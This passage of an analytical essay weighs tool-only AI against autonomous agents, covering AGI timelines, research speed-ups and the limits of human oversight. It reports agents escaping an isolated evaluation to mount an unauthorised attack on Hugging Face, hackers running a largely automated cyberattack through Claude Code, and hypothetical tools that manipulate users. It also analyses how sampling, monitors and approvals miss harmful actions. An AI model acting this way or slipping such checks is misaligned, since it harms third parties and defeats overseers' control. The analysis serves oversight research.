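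Like Gwern, Ngo expects efficiency to push people out of the loop. He argues that once even the chief executive has nothing to add, the narrow systems become one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, take up Drexler's idea now that AI agents exist. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that are each well short of AGI but have complementary skills. They say safety researchers have neglected this hypothesis.

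The paper's example is a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

Agents can have complementary skills even when similar models run them. One may have access to a database that another lacks. A harness designed for legal work may lead an agent through steps that suit a contract but hinder it when it writes software. Tomašev and colleagues also list weaknesses that agents might overcome by working in groups, such as limited memory and an inability to finish long tasks. Single agents have since become much better at long tasks, as METR's time horizons show.

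The agents in a patchwork also need standard ways to communicate with tools and with each other. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to use outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers pass tasks to one another. With such standards, an agent that lacks a skill can find another agent that has it. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves.

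The third ingredient is the replacement of human workers. Each job that a company transfers to an agent adds a skill to the network. If integrating agents remains expensive, the network stays sparse and patchwork AGI comes later, but if standards make integration cheap, the network could grow faster than its safety measures. According to the paper, the change might start slowly because reorganising around a new technology often makes firms less productive at first.

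People may remain part of the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues admit that including them could make the idea trivial, since a group that includes people can already do whatever people can, so they look at what the people do. If agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work, the group still counts as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. These roles are the reverse of those in the equivalence claim, where the person chooses the goal and the AI supplies the skill.

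No single test would show that a patchwork of agents had become general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. The patchwork might become general gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduces better software for assigning tasks.

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how both could happen. In the model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses whether to go first or give way. If both go first, each loses 1 point. If both give way, each gets 3, and if they choose differently, one gets 6 and the other 2. Agents who choose independently average 2.5 points in equilibrium, while agents who know their roles average 4, a gain of 1.5 points per meeting.

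Roles become self-sustaining when the loop gain exceeds 1. The loop gain is the product of four factors: how long agents keep a recognisable identity, how well they reason, how clearly they can read one another's signals, and how strong their shared conventions are. Halving any factor therefore halves the gain. Roles emerge at a gain of 1.6, but if the company running the platform makes the signals half as clear, the gain falls to 0.8 and roles don't emerge. Depending on the mix of conventions, roles may appear one after another or all at once with little warning.

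This is a theoretical result about simplified agents, and its roles are only agreements about who does what. They help agents that already have the necessary skills, but they don't give the group any knowledge its members lack.

### Why coordination limits a team

Complementary skills are useful only if the agents can work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model that separates competence from coordination. Competence is how well someone does a task such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, for example by passing on information without losing the important parts.

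In their worked example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers score the reverse. If a team's average scores are *a* for coding and *b* for writing, its competence is:

*L* = 2/(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays low if either score is low. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with as many coders as writers averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence".

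An AI that scores 4 at both tasks has a competence of 4, more than twice that of any coder or writer alone, but the mixed team still beats it if they coordinate equally well. Adding copies of the AI doesn't close the gap in competence, because identical copies have the same average scores as one and so can't gain from variety as different specialists can.

Coordination determines how large a team should be. With *m* workers whose average coordination score is *c*, output per worker in the example is:

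*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last factor is the net loss from coordination, which grows with team size as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when *m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

| Average coordination score | Best team size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
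| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit: a larger team always produces more per worker |

Better coding or writing raises output at every team size but doesn't change which size is best. The example includes two workers who are good only at coordinating, scoring 1 at both tasks and 0.97 at coordination. Each would earn 0.70 units alone and rank last on a benchmark that tested workers one at a time, but each earns 2.41 in a team because their presence raises the best team size from six to seven.

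Imas and colleagues then add AI that firms can copy at a fixed cost. They divide its development into four regimes and calculate what happens to the 14 people in the example. Some of the output goes to a large market and some to a small one.

| Regime | AI's task skills | AI's coordination | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average, but not above the best person at every task | At least the human average, but below 1 | AI teams have about seven copies. Everyone keeps a job, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90. |
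| Supercompetent AI | Above every person | At most 1 | AI teams stay at about seven copies. Coordinators earn more than specialists. |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best person at every task | Above 1 | One giant AI firm takes over the large market. Specialists keep their jobs, but some coordinators lose theirs. |
| Superintelligence | Above every person | Above 1 | A giant AI firm again supplies the large market. Specialists still work in the small one, but coordinators don't. |

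The third regime is the most relevant to narrow tools. In it, AI with unremarkable skills takes over a large market because its copies work together so well. If the model is right about this, a limit on each system's skill would not necessarily limit what a large group of them could do.

Imas and colleagues stress that these model results are not forecasts. They chose the formulas to make the example concrete. The fourth row covers only AI that has just reached superintelligence, so it doesn't show that specialists would still have work if the AI kept improving.

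AI could plausibly coordinate better than people. Copies of a model can share their complete working notes, while a person has to summarise for a colleague and loses detail. Copies may also pursue a common objective without career concerns of their own. But Imas and colleagues treat whether and when AI will cross the threshold as a question for experiments.

### How well groups of agents work today

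In tests so far, AI agents have had serious problems coordinating. Imas and colleagues cite one study in which systems of several language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the system and the test. The causes included agents working at cross purposes, information lost in handoffs between agents, and poor checking. In another study, adding agents reduced performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depended on the last. Both studies date from 2025, so newer agents may do better.

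More recent evidence also favours the single agent. Imas and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. OpenAI's researchers report that agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour. Groups sometimes coordinate when nobody wants them to, as about 700 OpenAI agents did in an unauthorised attack in July 2026.

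For the patchwork hypothesis, it matters whether groups of AI models succeed because their members have different skills or merely because many of them work at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that specialisation in today's groups is often superficial. The "lawyer" and the "accountant" may be the same general model with different instructions, so the efficiency gains often come from working in parallel. The paper leaves open how far a group of similar language models can achieve more together than its members could separately.

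Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about groups whose members are already AGIs. They consider such groups one of four routes to superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Agents could form fully automated companies or trade with one another in markets. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, removing the need for many layers of managers. Specialisation might also free resources that the group could invest in more agents and further specialisation. That would be a form of self-improvement, but they say it is unclear whether it will play a major or a minor role.

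Today's groups of agents are weak evidence that narrow systems can combine into something general, because most of their breadth comes from the general model that each agent runs on. A real test of Drexler's theory would use components that each lack most human skills, and measure how many unfamiliar tasks they can complete together without a general model to coordinate them.

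## Whether development limited to tools would reach AGI later, and by how much

Even a tool that never becomes general or autonomous can bring AGI closer, because AI researchers can use it. A coding assistant built for banks will also find bugs in the programs that train new models, and software that summarises papers for biologists can summarise papers on neural networks. Companies that sell these products can therefore speed up the work of companies trying to build AGI, even if they don't want AGI themselves.

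A rule that allowed tools but banned agents might only delay AGI. It makes sense to ask how long the delay would be only if AGI doesn't have to be autonomous, because nobody could build an autonomous AGI without breaking the rule.

### A simple model of research speed

The simplest way to estimate the delay is to treat AGI as a fixed amount of research:

time to AGI = remaining work / research speed

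Suppose the remaining work would take six years at today's pace. It would take four years if AI assistants made research 1.5 times as fast, and two years if agents made it three times as fast. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

On these assumptions, development limited to tools would reach AGI two years later than development with agents, but two years earlier than at today's pace. Defenders of tools tend to have the first comparison in mind and critics the second, and the two are compatible.

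The length of the delay depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Years to AGI with tools only | Years to AGI with agents | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 2 | 2 years |
| Twelve years of work remain | 8 | 4 | 4 years |
| Agents only double the speed | 4 | 3 | 1 year |
| AI can't speed up half of the six years | 5 | 4 | 1 year |

The last row allows for steps that better software doesn't shorten, such as building data centres or waiting for a large training run. Better tools also shorten the delay. If they made research 2.5 times as fast, the tools-only path would take 2.4 years and the delay would be less than five months. For a country that wants both excellent tools and a long wait for AGI, the first goal may therefore work against the second.

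The model also holds speed constant, although each improvement in AI can speed up later research. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that this probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule it out. If an explosion did occur, the agent path could be much shorter than two years, making the delay from keeping to tools correspondingly longer.

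### How much AI has sped up AI research

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and all their figures are self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

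Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In March, it also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Claude Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

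Making researchers four times as productive speeds up research by less than four times, because they still have to wait for experiments. If people's own work takes up 60% of a project and waiting takes up the rest, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/(0.4 + 0.6/4), or about 1.8 times. Anthropic has run into similar limits. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and its staff come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Anthropic also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in a system card, the document it publishes about a new AI model's abilities and risks. That finding is compatible with the poll, and is a better guide than the poll to the speed in the model.

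Anthropic's code output is more direct evidence on the difference between tools and agents. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 through 2024, even though staff could copy code from chatbots by the end of that period. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer without help. On this measure, nearly all of the gain came from agents. But the models also improved over those years, so better tools might have raised output too. A chatbot may also save time by explaining a method or catching a mistake, without adding any code.

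Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much the original program could be improved, and that it is not a speed-up of real training.

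A second experiment gave Claude agents more freedom. They designed all their own experiments on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the best the stronger model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

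Deciding what to try next is harder for the models. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work when a person had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

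In these tests, the models only gave advice, which a tool can do. If research comes to depend mainly on choosing experiments well, a tool with good judgement could speed it up nearly as much as an agent, and the delay from building only tools would be short. Agents would have a larger advantage if progress depends on running many experiments at once.

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. That share was under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at this level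 or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of it is at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The 26% is a share of the work, so the same index is compatible with quite different research speeds, depending on how much time Claude saves at each level. If it were a share of working time, and Claude finished that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% at the next level down also took half as long, research would go about 2.4 times as fast.

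OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI's researchers had also gained more computing power, so the record can't be attributed to the agents alone.

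Agents still rarely handled high-level planning, and a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes OpenAI conceding that it is still learning how to measure research done with agents.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), a small independent study, found a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they do show that an agent can write working code without producing good research. The study didn't measure how much time an agent would save a researcher who stayed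 in charge.

The evidence supports the view that agents speed up research, though probably by less than the figures for code suggest. The model's threefold speed-up is best read as a guess about future agents. Today's pace already includes whatever help agents give, so a rule against them could slow research below that pace. If researchers limited to tools worked at 80% of today's pace, the six years of work would take seven and a half.

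### The Foresight Institute's tool scenario for 2035

The best-known attempt to describe a future built on tools is the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, published in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two scenarios for 2035 as part of the institute's Existential Hope programme. In the "d/acc" pathway, development is decentralised and democratic, and favours defensive technology. In the other, developers concentrate on powerful, controllable systems with limited agency, many of them narrow. Petrini and Erkers use this second scenario to ask how many of the benefits people expect from AGI such systems could provide.

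Petrini and Erkers developed the scenarios through interviews with experts and several rounds of written feedback. The 13 contributors to the tool scenario include Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. The Foresight Institute presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. The tool scenario therefore helps readers judge whether such a future is coherent, but gives little reason to think that future is likely or to expect AGI by any particular date.

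According to the project, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a tool future, at least in the near term. This surprised one reader of the Foresight Institute's announcement. In his survey of Effective Altruism Forum users, only one of 39 votes went to banning AI agents, though he noted that the question implied a permanent ban. One of the project's authors replied that interviewees mostly saw tools as an interim solution and might have reacted quite differently to a future "locked in forever". They liked tools because people could still develop AGI later, once society was better prepared.

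These people had agreed to help imagine such futures, and at least one of them, Aguirre, campaigns for AI tools, so their preference may not be typical of experts.

The project also posted questions about milestones in each scenario on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A contest offering $5,000 to the eight best commenters ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030.

### What a year or two would be worth

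An interim limit gains less time than it lasts, because research continues while it is in force. In the original example, suppose that governments permit only tools for two years and then permit agents. Researchers working at 1.5 times today's pace get through three years' worth of the remaining work. Agents then finish the other three at three times today's pace, in one year. AGI arrives after three years instead of two, so the two-year limit has gained one year. In general:

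delay = length of limit × (1 − tool speed/agent speed)

Aguirre wants people to hold off on replacing humans with machines "at least for a while". In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep The Future Human, he proposes using the time to build other forms of AI and the institutions to manage them. Safety researchers could also use the time to learn to check what advanced systems are doing.

Delaying AGI may not help safety research, because AI speeds up that research as well. Suppose that at today's pace, building AGI would take six years and making it safe would take seven. If tools made both kinds of work 1.5 times as fast, AGI would take four years and the safety work 4.7. If agents made both three times as fast, AGI would take two years and the safety work 2.3. The safety work would finish about eight months after AGI with tools, and about four months after it with agents. The delay helps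 only if safety work gains ground on capability work, for example because people and computers are moved from one to the other.

Having more time doesn't necessarily lead companies to make that change. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out. Both figures are conservative, since Anthropic classified work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. But at shares like these, companies would spend most of an extra year building more capable systems unless a law or an agreement required them to use it differently.

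The case for delay is stronger for institutions, because better AI doesn't speed them up nearly as much. A legislature has to debate a law, and an inspectorate has to hire and train its staff. As Anthropic points out, more intelligence can't make an election happen before its constitutional date. If a country needs three years to set up a competent regulator, the regulator will be ready before AGI on the four-year path but not on the two-year path.

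Repairs can take calendar time too. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, and that patching them then became the bottleneck. Extra time would let people fix more of these flaws before capable agents could exploit them. The example also supports building strong tools, since a tool can find the flaws.

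A year or two is small compared with the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. That survey used a demanding definition, which explains part of the gap. Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Because these estimates are so far apart, nobody could tell from AGI's arrival date whether limiting development to tools had delayed it by a year.

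A delay can matter a great deal even if it is much shorter than the range of forecasts. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the ten years from 2028 to 2037, and a regulator will be ready at the start of 2031. AGI has a three in ten chance of arriving before the regulator is ready. If a two-year delay moves the range to 2030 to 2039, that chance falls to one in ten. The same delay would make no difference if AGI were certain to come after 2040, because the regulator would be ready anyway.

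### The overhang objection

Critics worry that tools will keep improving during the delay and make the eventual step to agents more abrupt. They call this an overhang, meaning unused capability that a later change can release all at once. Since the first agents could use plans from those tools, people would lose the chance to learn from clumsy agents whose mistakes did little damage.

Tools that improve from below human level to about human level at planning help agents more than people, because people could already plan that well and the agents couldn't. Making a tool more reliable might therefore do little for its present users but help a future agent a lot.

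Suppose, in the research-speed model, that tools improve and companies accumulate chips during a two-year limit, so that agents afterward make research six times as fast as today instead of three times.

| Path | Years to AGI | Years with agents before AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents permitted from the start | 2 | 2 |
| Two-year limit, then a threefold speed-up | 3 | 1 |
| Two-year limit, then a sixfold speed-up | 2.5 | 0.5 |

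In the last row, the limit still postpones AGI, but by only six months, and people have a quarter as long to learn from working agents before it arrives. Which path is safer depends on how much of the preparation requires experience with working agents. Finding out how agents misbehave often requires it, though writing laws and patching software mostly don't. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened its security, testing and monitoring. People studying only tools might not have discovered the weaknesses in those safeguards.

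Some critics conclude that developers should build agents sooner and hold back the tools that plan and forecast. This follows only if agents will be built whatever anyone does, which is close to the inevitability claim. Following their advice would also mean giving up useful tools now and taking on the risks of agents early, in the hope that small accidents will teach people enough to prevent large ones.

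Even if the public used only tools, researchers could still study agents. Laboratories could put each new model in a harness, let it act in an isolated environment, and record how much more it can do than the last one. But containment would have to be much better than it has been, since the Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated.

Repeated tests of this kind would also provide evidence on the objection. If each new tool makes contained agents only slightly more capable, there is little overhang and the delay is probably worth having. Large jumps would be evidence against the delay, as would a finding that safety methods developed on tools fail when the same model acts by itself. Regulators would also need to know how much more agents speed up research than tools do. A company could estimate this by giving some research teams agents and others only assistants,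 with the same computing power, and comparing the finished research instead of the code.

The part of the overhang that comes from chips is easier to prevent. A limit on autonomy alone lets companies keep building data centres, and the first agents they are allowed to run can use all of them at once. Adding a cap on computation, like the one Aguirre favours, would give the agents less hardware to start with, though they would still have the better tools.

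## What people can still control when AI stays a tool

Defenders of AI tools want to delay AGI. They also expect people to stay in control for as long as AI remains a tool, and that control would be valuable even if AGI arrived just as soon.

### Five powers over a system

A person who fully controls an AI system can understand what it is doing, redirect it to another goal, block a particular action, stop it altogether, and undo what it has done. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) gives a similar list, but with limits on behaviour instead of undoing.

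| Power | With a tool | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Possible if the person can follow the explanation | The same, but often with less time |
| Redirect | Before every action | When the agent checks in or someone interrupts it |
| Refuse | The person does nothing | Someone must have set up an approval step or a barrier |
| Stop | The person stops asking | Someone must notice in time and have a switch that works |
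| Undo | Depends on the action | Depends on the action, and there may be many more of them |

Keeping AI a tool helps people most with refusing and stopping, because they can do either by doing nothing. Unlike a tool, an agent can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on, a problem that *Who Can Say No?* (2026) raises.

The other powers are less secure. Redirecting a system helps only if it interprets the new instruction as the person meant it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that a system that takes instructions literally is unsafe. For example, a self-driving car told to stop might stop in the fast lane of a motorway. People can also undo only some of what a system does. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but can't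 take back an email that a stranger has already read.

### Why autonomy and control pull against each other

Aguirre regards autonomy and control as nearly opposites, because control requires human input, and an autonomous system operates without it. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he gives the example of a version of himself who thinks and moves a thousand times faster, and whom nobody could control against his will.

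Controlling him would be hard even if he wanted to be a good employee. If his manager told him to invent a fusion reactor, he would soon have questions, such as whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. A manager who took one minute to answer would keep him waiting for almost 17 hours of his own time, and one who slept for eight hours would be gone for 11 months. He would probably make most of the decisions himself, so the manager would lose control without any disobedience.

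*Control Inversion* makes the same point with a chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. Ten 40-hour working weeks pass at the company during each night's sleep. In Jack Clark's description of the analogy in *Import AI 435* (2025), the staff develop well-meaning ways to work around the boss. Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this quite persuasive.

Even a fast system can wait for people. A chat assistant writes a page in seconds and then does nothing for a week if the user doesn't reply. The faster a system is, the more it could have done while waiting for people to review its work, which gives them a reason to drop the reviews. But they lose control only when they let the system continue without them.

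People can also set an agent's limits without approving each action. A shop owner who gives a buyer a budget of $5,000 doesn't see every order but still decides how much the buyer can spend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) predicts that people will increasingly govern AI this way, by keeping authority over its objectives, its operating boundaries and the procedures for intervening. Aguirre's standard for tools allows this, since Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* requires only that a tool be controllable to a degree that matches its capability.

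*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which mandatory approvals held back the most intelligent agents disproportionately. Amdahl's law explains why. A ten-day wait for approval adds little to a project that takes a person several months, but it makes up most of the total time when an agent can do the rest in a day.

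The simulation supports the idea that people can slow down a system much cleverer than themselves, as long as it can't bypass the approvals and its owner doesn't remove them.

Aguirre's argument is strongest for superintelligence, which would exceed people in complexity and depth of thought as well as speed. He compares people controlling such a system to a fern controlling General Motors. No such system exists to test this on, and *Control Inversion* allows that control might be possible in theory using formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to meet their specifications. For today's agents, it is more useful to ask whether the limits hold.

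### Safe and controlled are different things

Aguirre also distinguishes safety from control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children don't control them. An employee may disagree with the chief executive about almost everything and still follow orders. Aguirre doubts that people could control a superintelligence, so he thinks they would survive one only if it were aligned, meaning that it truly cared about what people care about.

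A tool offers control without any promise of safety. Its user decides what happens, but the user may be ignorant, careless or malicious.

### How many people it takes to check 1,000 agents

If 1,000 agents each take 30 actions an hour, together they take 30,000 an hour. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action can check 60 an hour, so checking every action requires 500 reviewers, or one for every two agents. If the agents become ten times as fast, they would need 5,000 reviewers.

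Organisations can reduce the work of checking agents' actions by reviewing a random sample, having software flag the risky ones for approval, or having each agent submit a plan at the start of an eight-hour day.

| What people check | Checks per hour | Reviewers needed | Chance that a person sees a given harmful action before it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 30,000 | 500 | 100% |
| A random 2% | 600 | 10 | 2% |
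| The 1% that software flags, if it flags 90% of harmful actions | 300 | 5, or 50 if each check takes ten minutes | 90% |
| One plan per agent per day, at ten minutes each | 125 on average | 21 | Depends on whether the plan reveals it |

Sampling an agent's actions is a reasonable way to find out that it often writes sloppy code, but a poor way to stop it from deleting a hospital's records, because a small sample will probably miss something that happens only once. If an agent does something harmful 50 times, a 2% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one instance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If it does so once, the chance is 2%.

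Most sampling also happens after the AI has acted. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) calls this oversight, which detects and remedies failures, whereas control aims to prevent them. An organisation that samples finished work therefore still has some oversight but has given up some control.

Reviewers can stop more dangerous actions by checking only those that software flags than by checking everything, because they get tired. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 actions are dangerous. If reviewers check all 30,000 and refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they stop about four. If software flags 300 actions, including 27 of the dangerous ones, and reviewers have ten minutes for each and refuse 80% of those 27, they stop about 22. The 80% is an assumption, but people probably look harder when nearly one in ten actions is dangerous than when one in a thousand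 is. The three dangerous actions the software misses go ahead without review.

OpenAI now uses a similar arrangement for agents in training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, software monitors the runs, adding about 20% to the computation it monitors, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false. If they can't, they must pause the run immediately, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The agent in the example above could take 30 more actions in that hour, so this oversight works only if the agent can't do much damage in that time.

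Keeping AI as a tool makes a shortage of reviewers noticeable because it slows the work down, though it doesn't add any reviewers. If ten reviewers can approve only 600 of 30,000 actions an hour, then with tools the rest wait. Agents take all 30,000, and nobody sees most of them, so the shortage goes unnoticed.

### Plans that people can't check

The power to refuse an AI tool's plan helps little if people can't tell a good plan from a bad one. Yudkowsky made this point a large part of his reply to Karnofsky in June 2012. He imagined a planning tool that produces a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. When people ask for an explanation, they can't even verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

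Yudkowsky thought that the obvious solution, making the tool prefer plans people can understand, would lead to other trouble. In an example he borrowed from one of his readers, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool displays a message saying that the patient will certainly die soon, and that text alone drives the patient to despair and suicide. The answer gets a perfect score because the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing.

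Changing what the tool is scored on doesn't easily fix this. A tool scored on accurate beliefs may destroy people by telling them true things, one scored on good outcomes may lie to bring them about, and one scored on pleasing people may talk them into taking drugs. He wrote that the instruction to only make suggestions is "just more English" until somebody turns it into a program.

People can check many answers without understanding how anyone found them, which is the best reply to the protein example. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work by hand, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Chemists could make the cancer protein and test it in cells, then in animals, then in patients. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked.

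Tests reveal only what somebody thought to measure, though, and some plans, such as a military strike, don't allow a trial. People can still turn down such a plan because they can't check it. They would lose some good plans that way, and a rival might accept the plans they turn down.

The suicide example applies only to a tool that scores its answers by how people will react to them. A route finder doesn't do this, and Bengio's Predictor is an attempt to build a much more capable system that doesn't either. Chat assistants are more worrying because developers train them partly on answers that people liked. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that some tools can manipulate their users, and that even a user who reads every answer may not notice.

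He wrote that he had tried, without much success, to describe precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions, but he did not claim that human approval was worthless.

### Approving without looking

Many people don't try to check the actions an AI tool proposes, like the testers who let through most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If a user approves everything, the tool is effectively an agent, limited only by how fast the user clicks.

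An organisation can reduce inattention, because it depends partly on how the work is arranged. Anthropic's testers were more careful early in a session, and its users were more critical of plans than of single commands, so people would probably give each decision more thought if they had fewer and larger ones to make.

Managers can also measure reviewers' attention. Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. A company could likewise plant one fake danger among every 200 proposed actions. A reviewer who checks 60 actions an hour would meet one about every three hours and 20 minutes, and someone who kept missing them would need a rest, better training or different work. The fakes would have to resemble real dangers, which is difficult if the real ones are subtle.

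It is reasonable to count a human reviewer as a safeguard if someone has measured how much the reviewer catches. A rule that only requires a person to click "approve" is very little evidence that the person will catch problems.

### When the person in charge is the danger

A user's control over an AI tool doesn't protect the people the user wants to harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* reports that Chinese hackers tricked Claude Code into carrying out a cyberattack on technology companies and government agencies. The hackers kept the control that mattered to them throughout, even though the attack was 80% to 90% automated. Anthropic thought it was probably the first large cyberattack documented with so little human involvement.

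Defenders of tools can answer that this was an agent, and that a tool would have left the hackers with more to do. If an attack takes 1,000 hours by hand, automating 80% to 90% of it leaves 100 to 200 hours, so the same people can carry out five to ten attacks in the time one used to take. A tool that only gave advice might halve the work, which would allow two attacks. With such a tool, large crimes would still need many people, any of whom might refuse, make a mistake or talk to the police.

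This answer works only for harms that require a great deal of labour. Where one dangerous response is enough, such as instructions for making a toxin, the safeguards have to limit what information the tool provides and who may use it. The answer also depends on the supplier being able to prevent customers from running the model in a loop, because criminals won't obey a law against adding the harness.

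### Influence that drains away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people as a whole may lose influence even if every user is careful and honest. It points out that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. For example, a state that collects most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore striking workers without losing much revenue.

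This can happen without any AI system seeking power or any single decision being a mistake. The losses reinforce one another, because people with less economic power find it harder to protect their political power. *Who Can Say No?* has a similar theme, that people give control away rather than having it taken from them.

People can lose influence even if AI stays a tool. If ten employees with excellent tools can do the work of 100, a company may keep a human in the loop for every decision and still dismiss 90 people, who can then no longer put pressure on it by withholding their labour. A rule about who approves each action protects the approvers' influence directly and everyone else's only indirectly.

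The best reply is that people have influence for reasons other than their work. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments court them because they vote. Citizens could also tax the companies that use AI, or own shares in them. On this view, laws can preserve people's influence after the economy stops needing their labour. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these laws last only if people have enough power to defend them, and pensioners live in states that still need other people's labour.

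Nobody has shown that this is happening on the scale the argument describes, and such a slow change would be hard to tell apart from ordinary economic change. Tools have an advantage over agents here because they need more people, so more people keep jobs in which their refusal matters, and voters have longer to notice the change.

### Agents outside their limits in 2026

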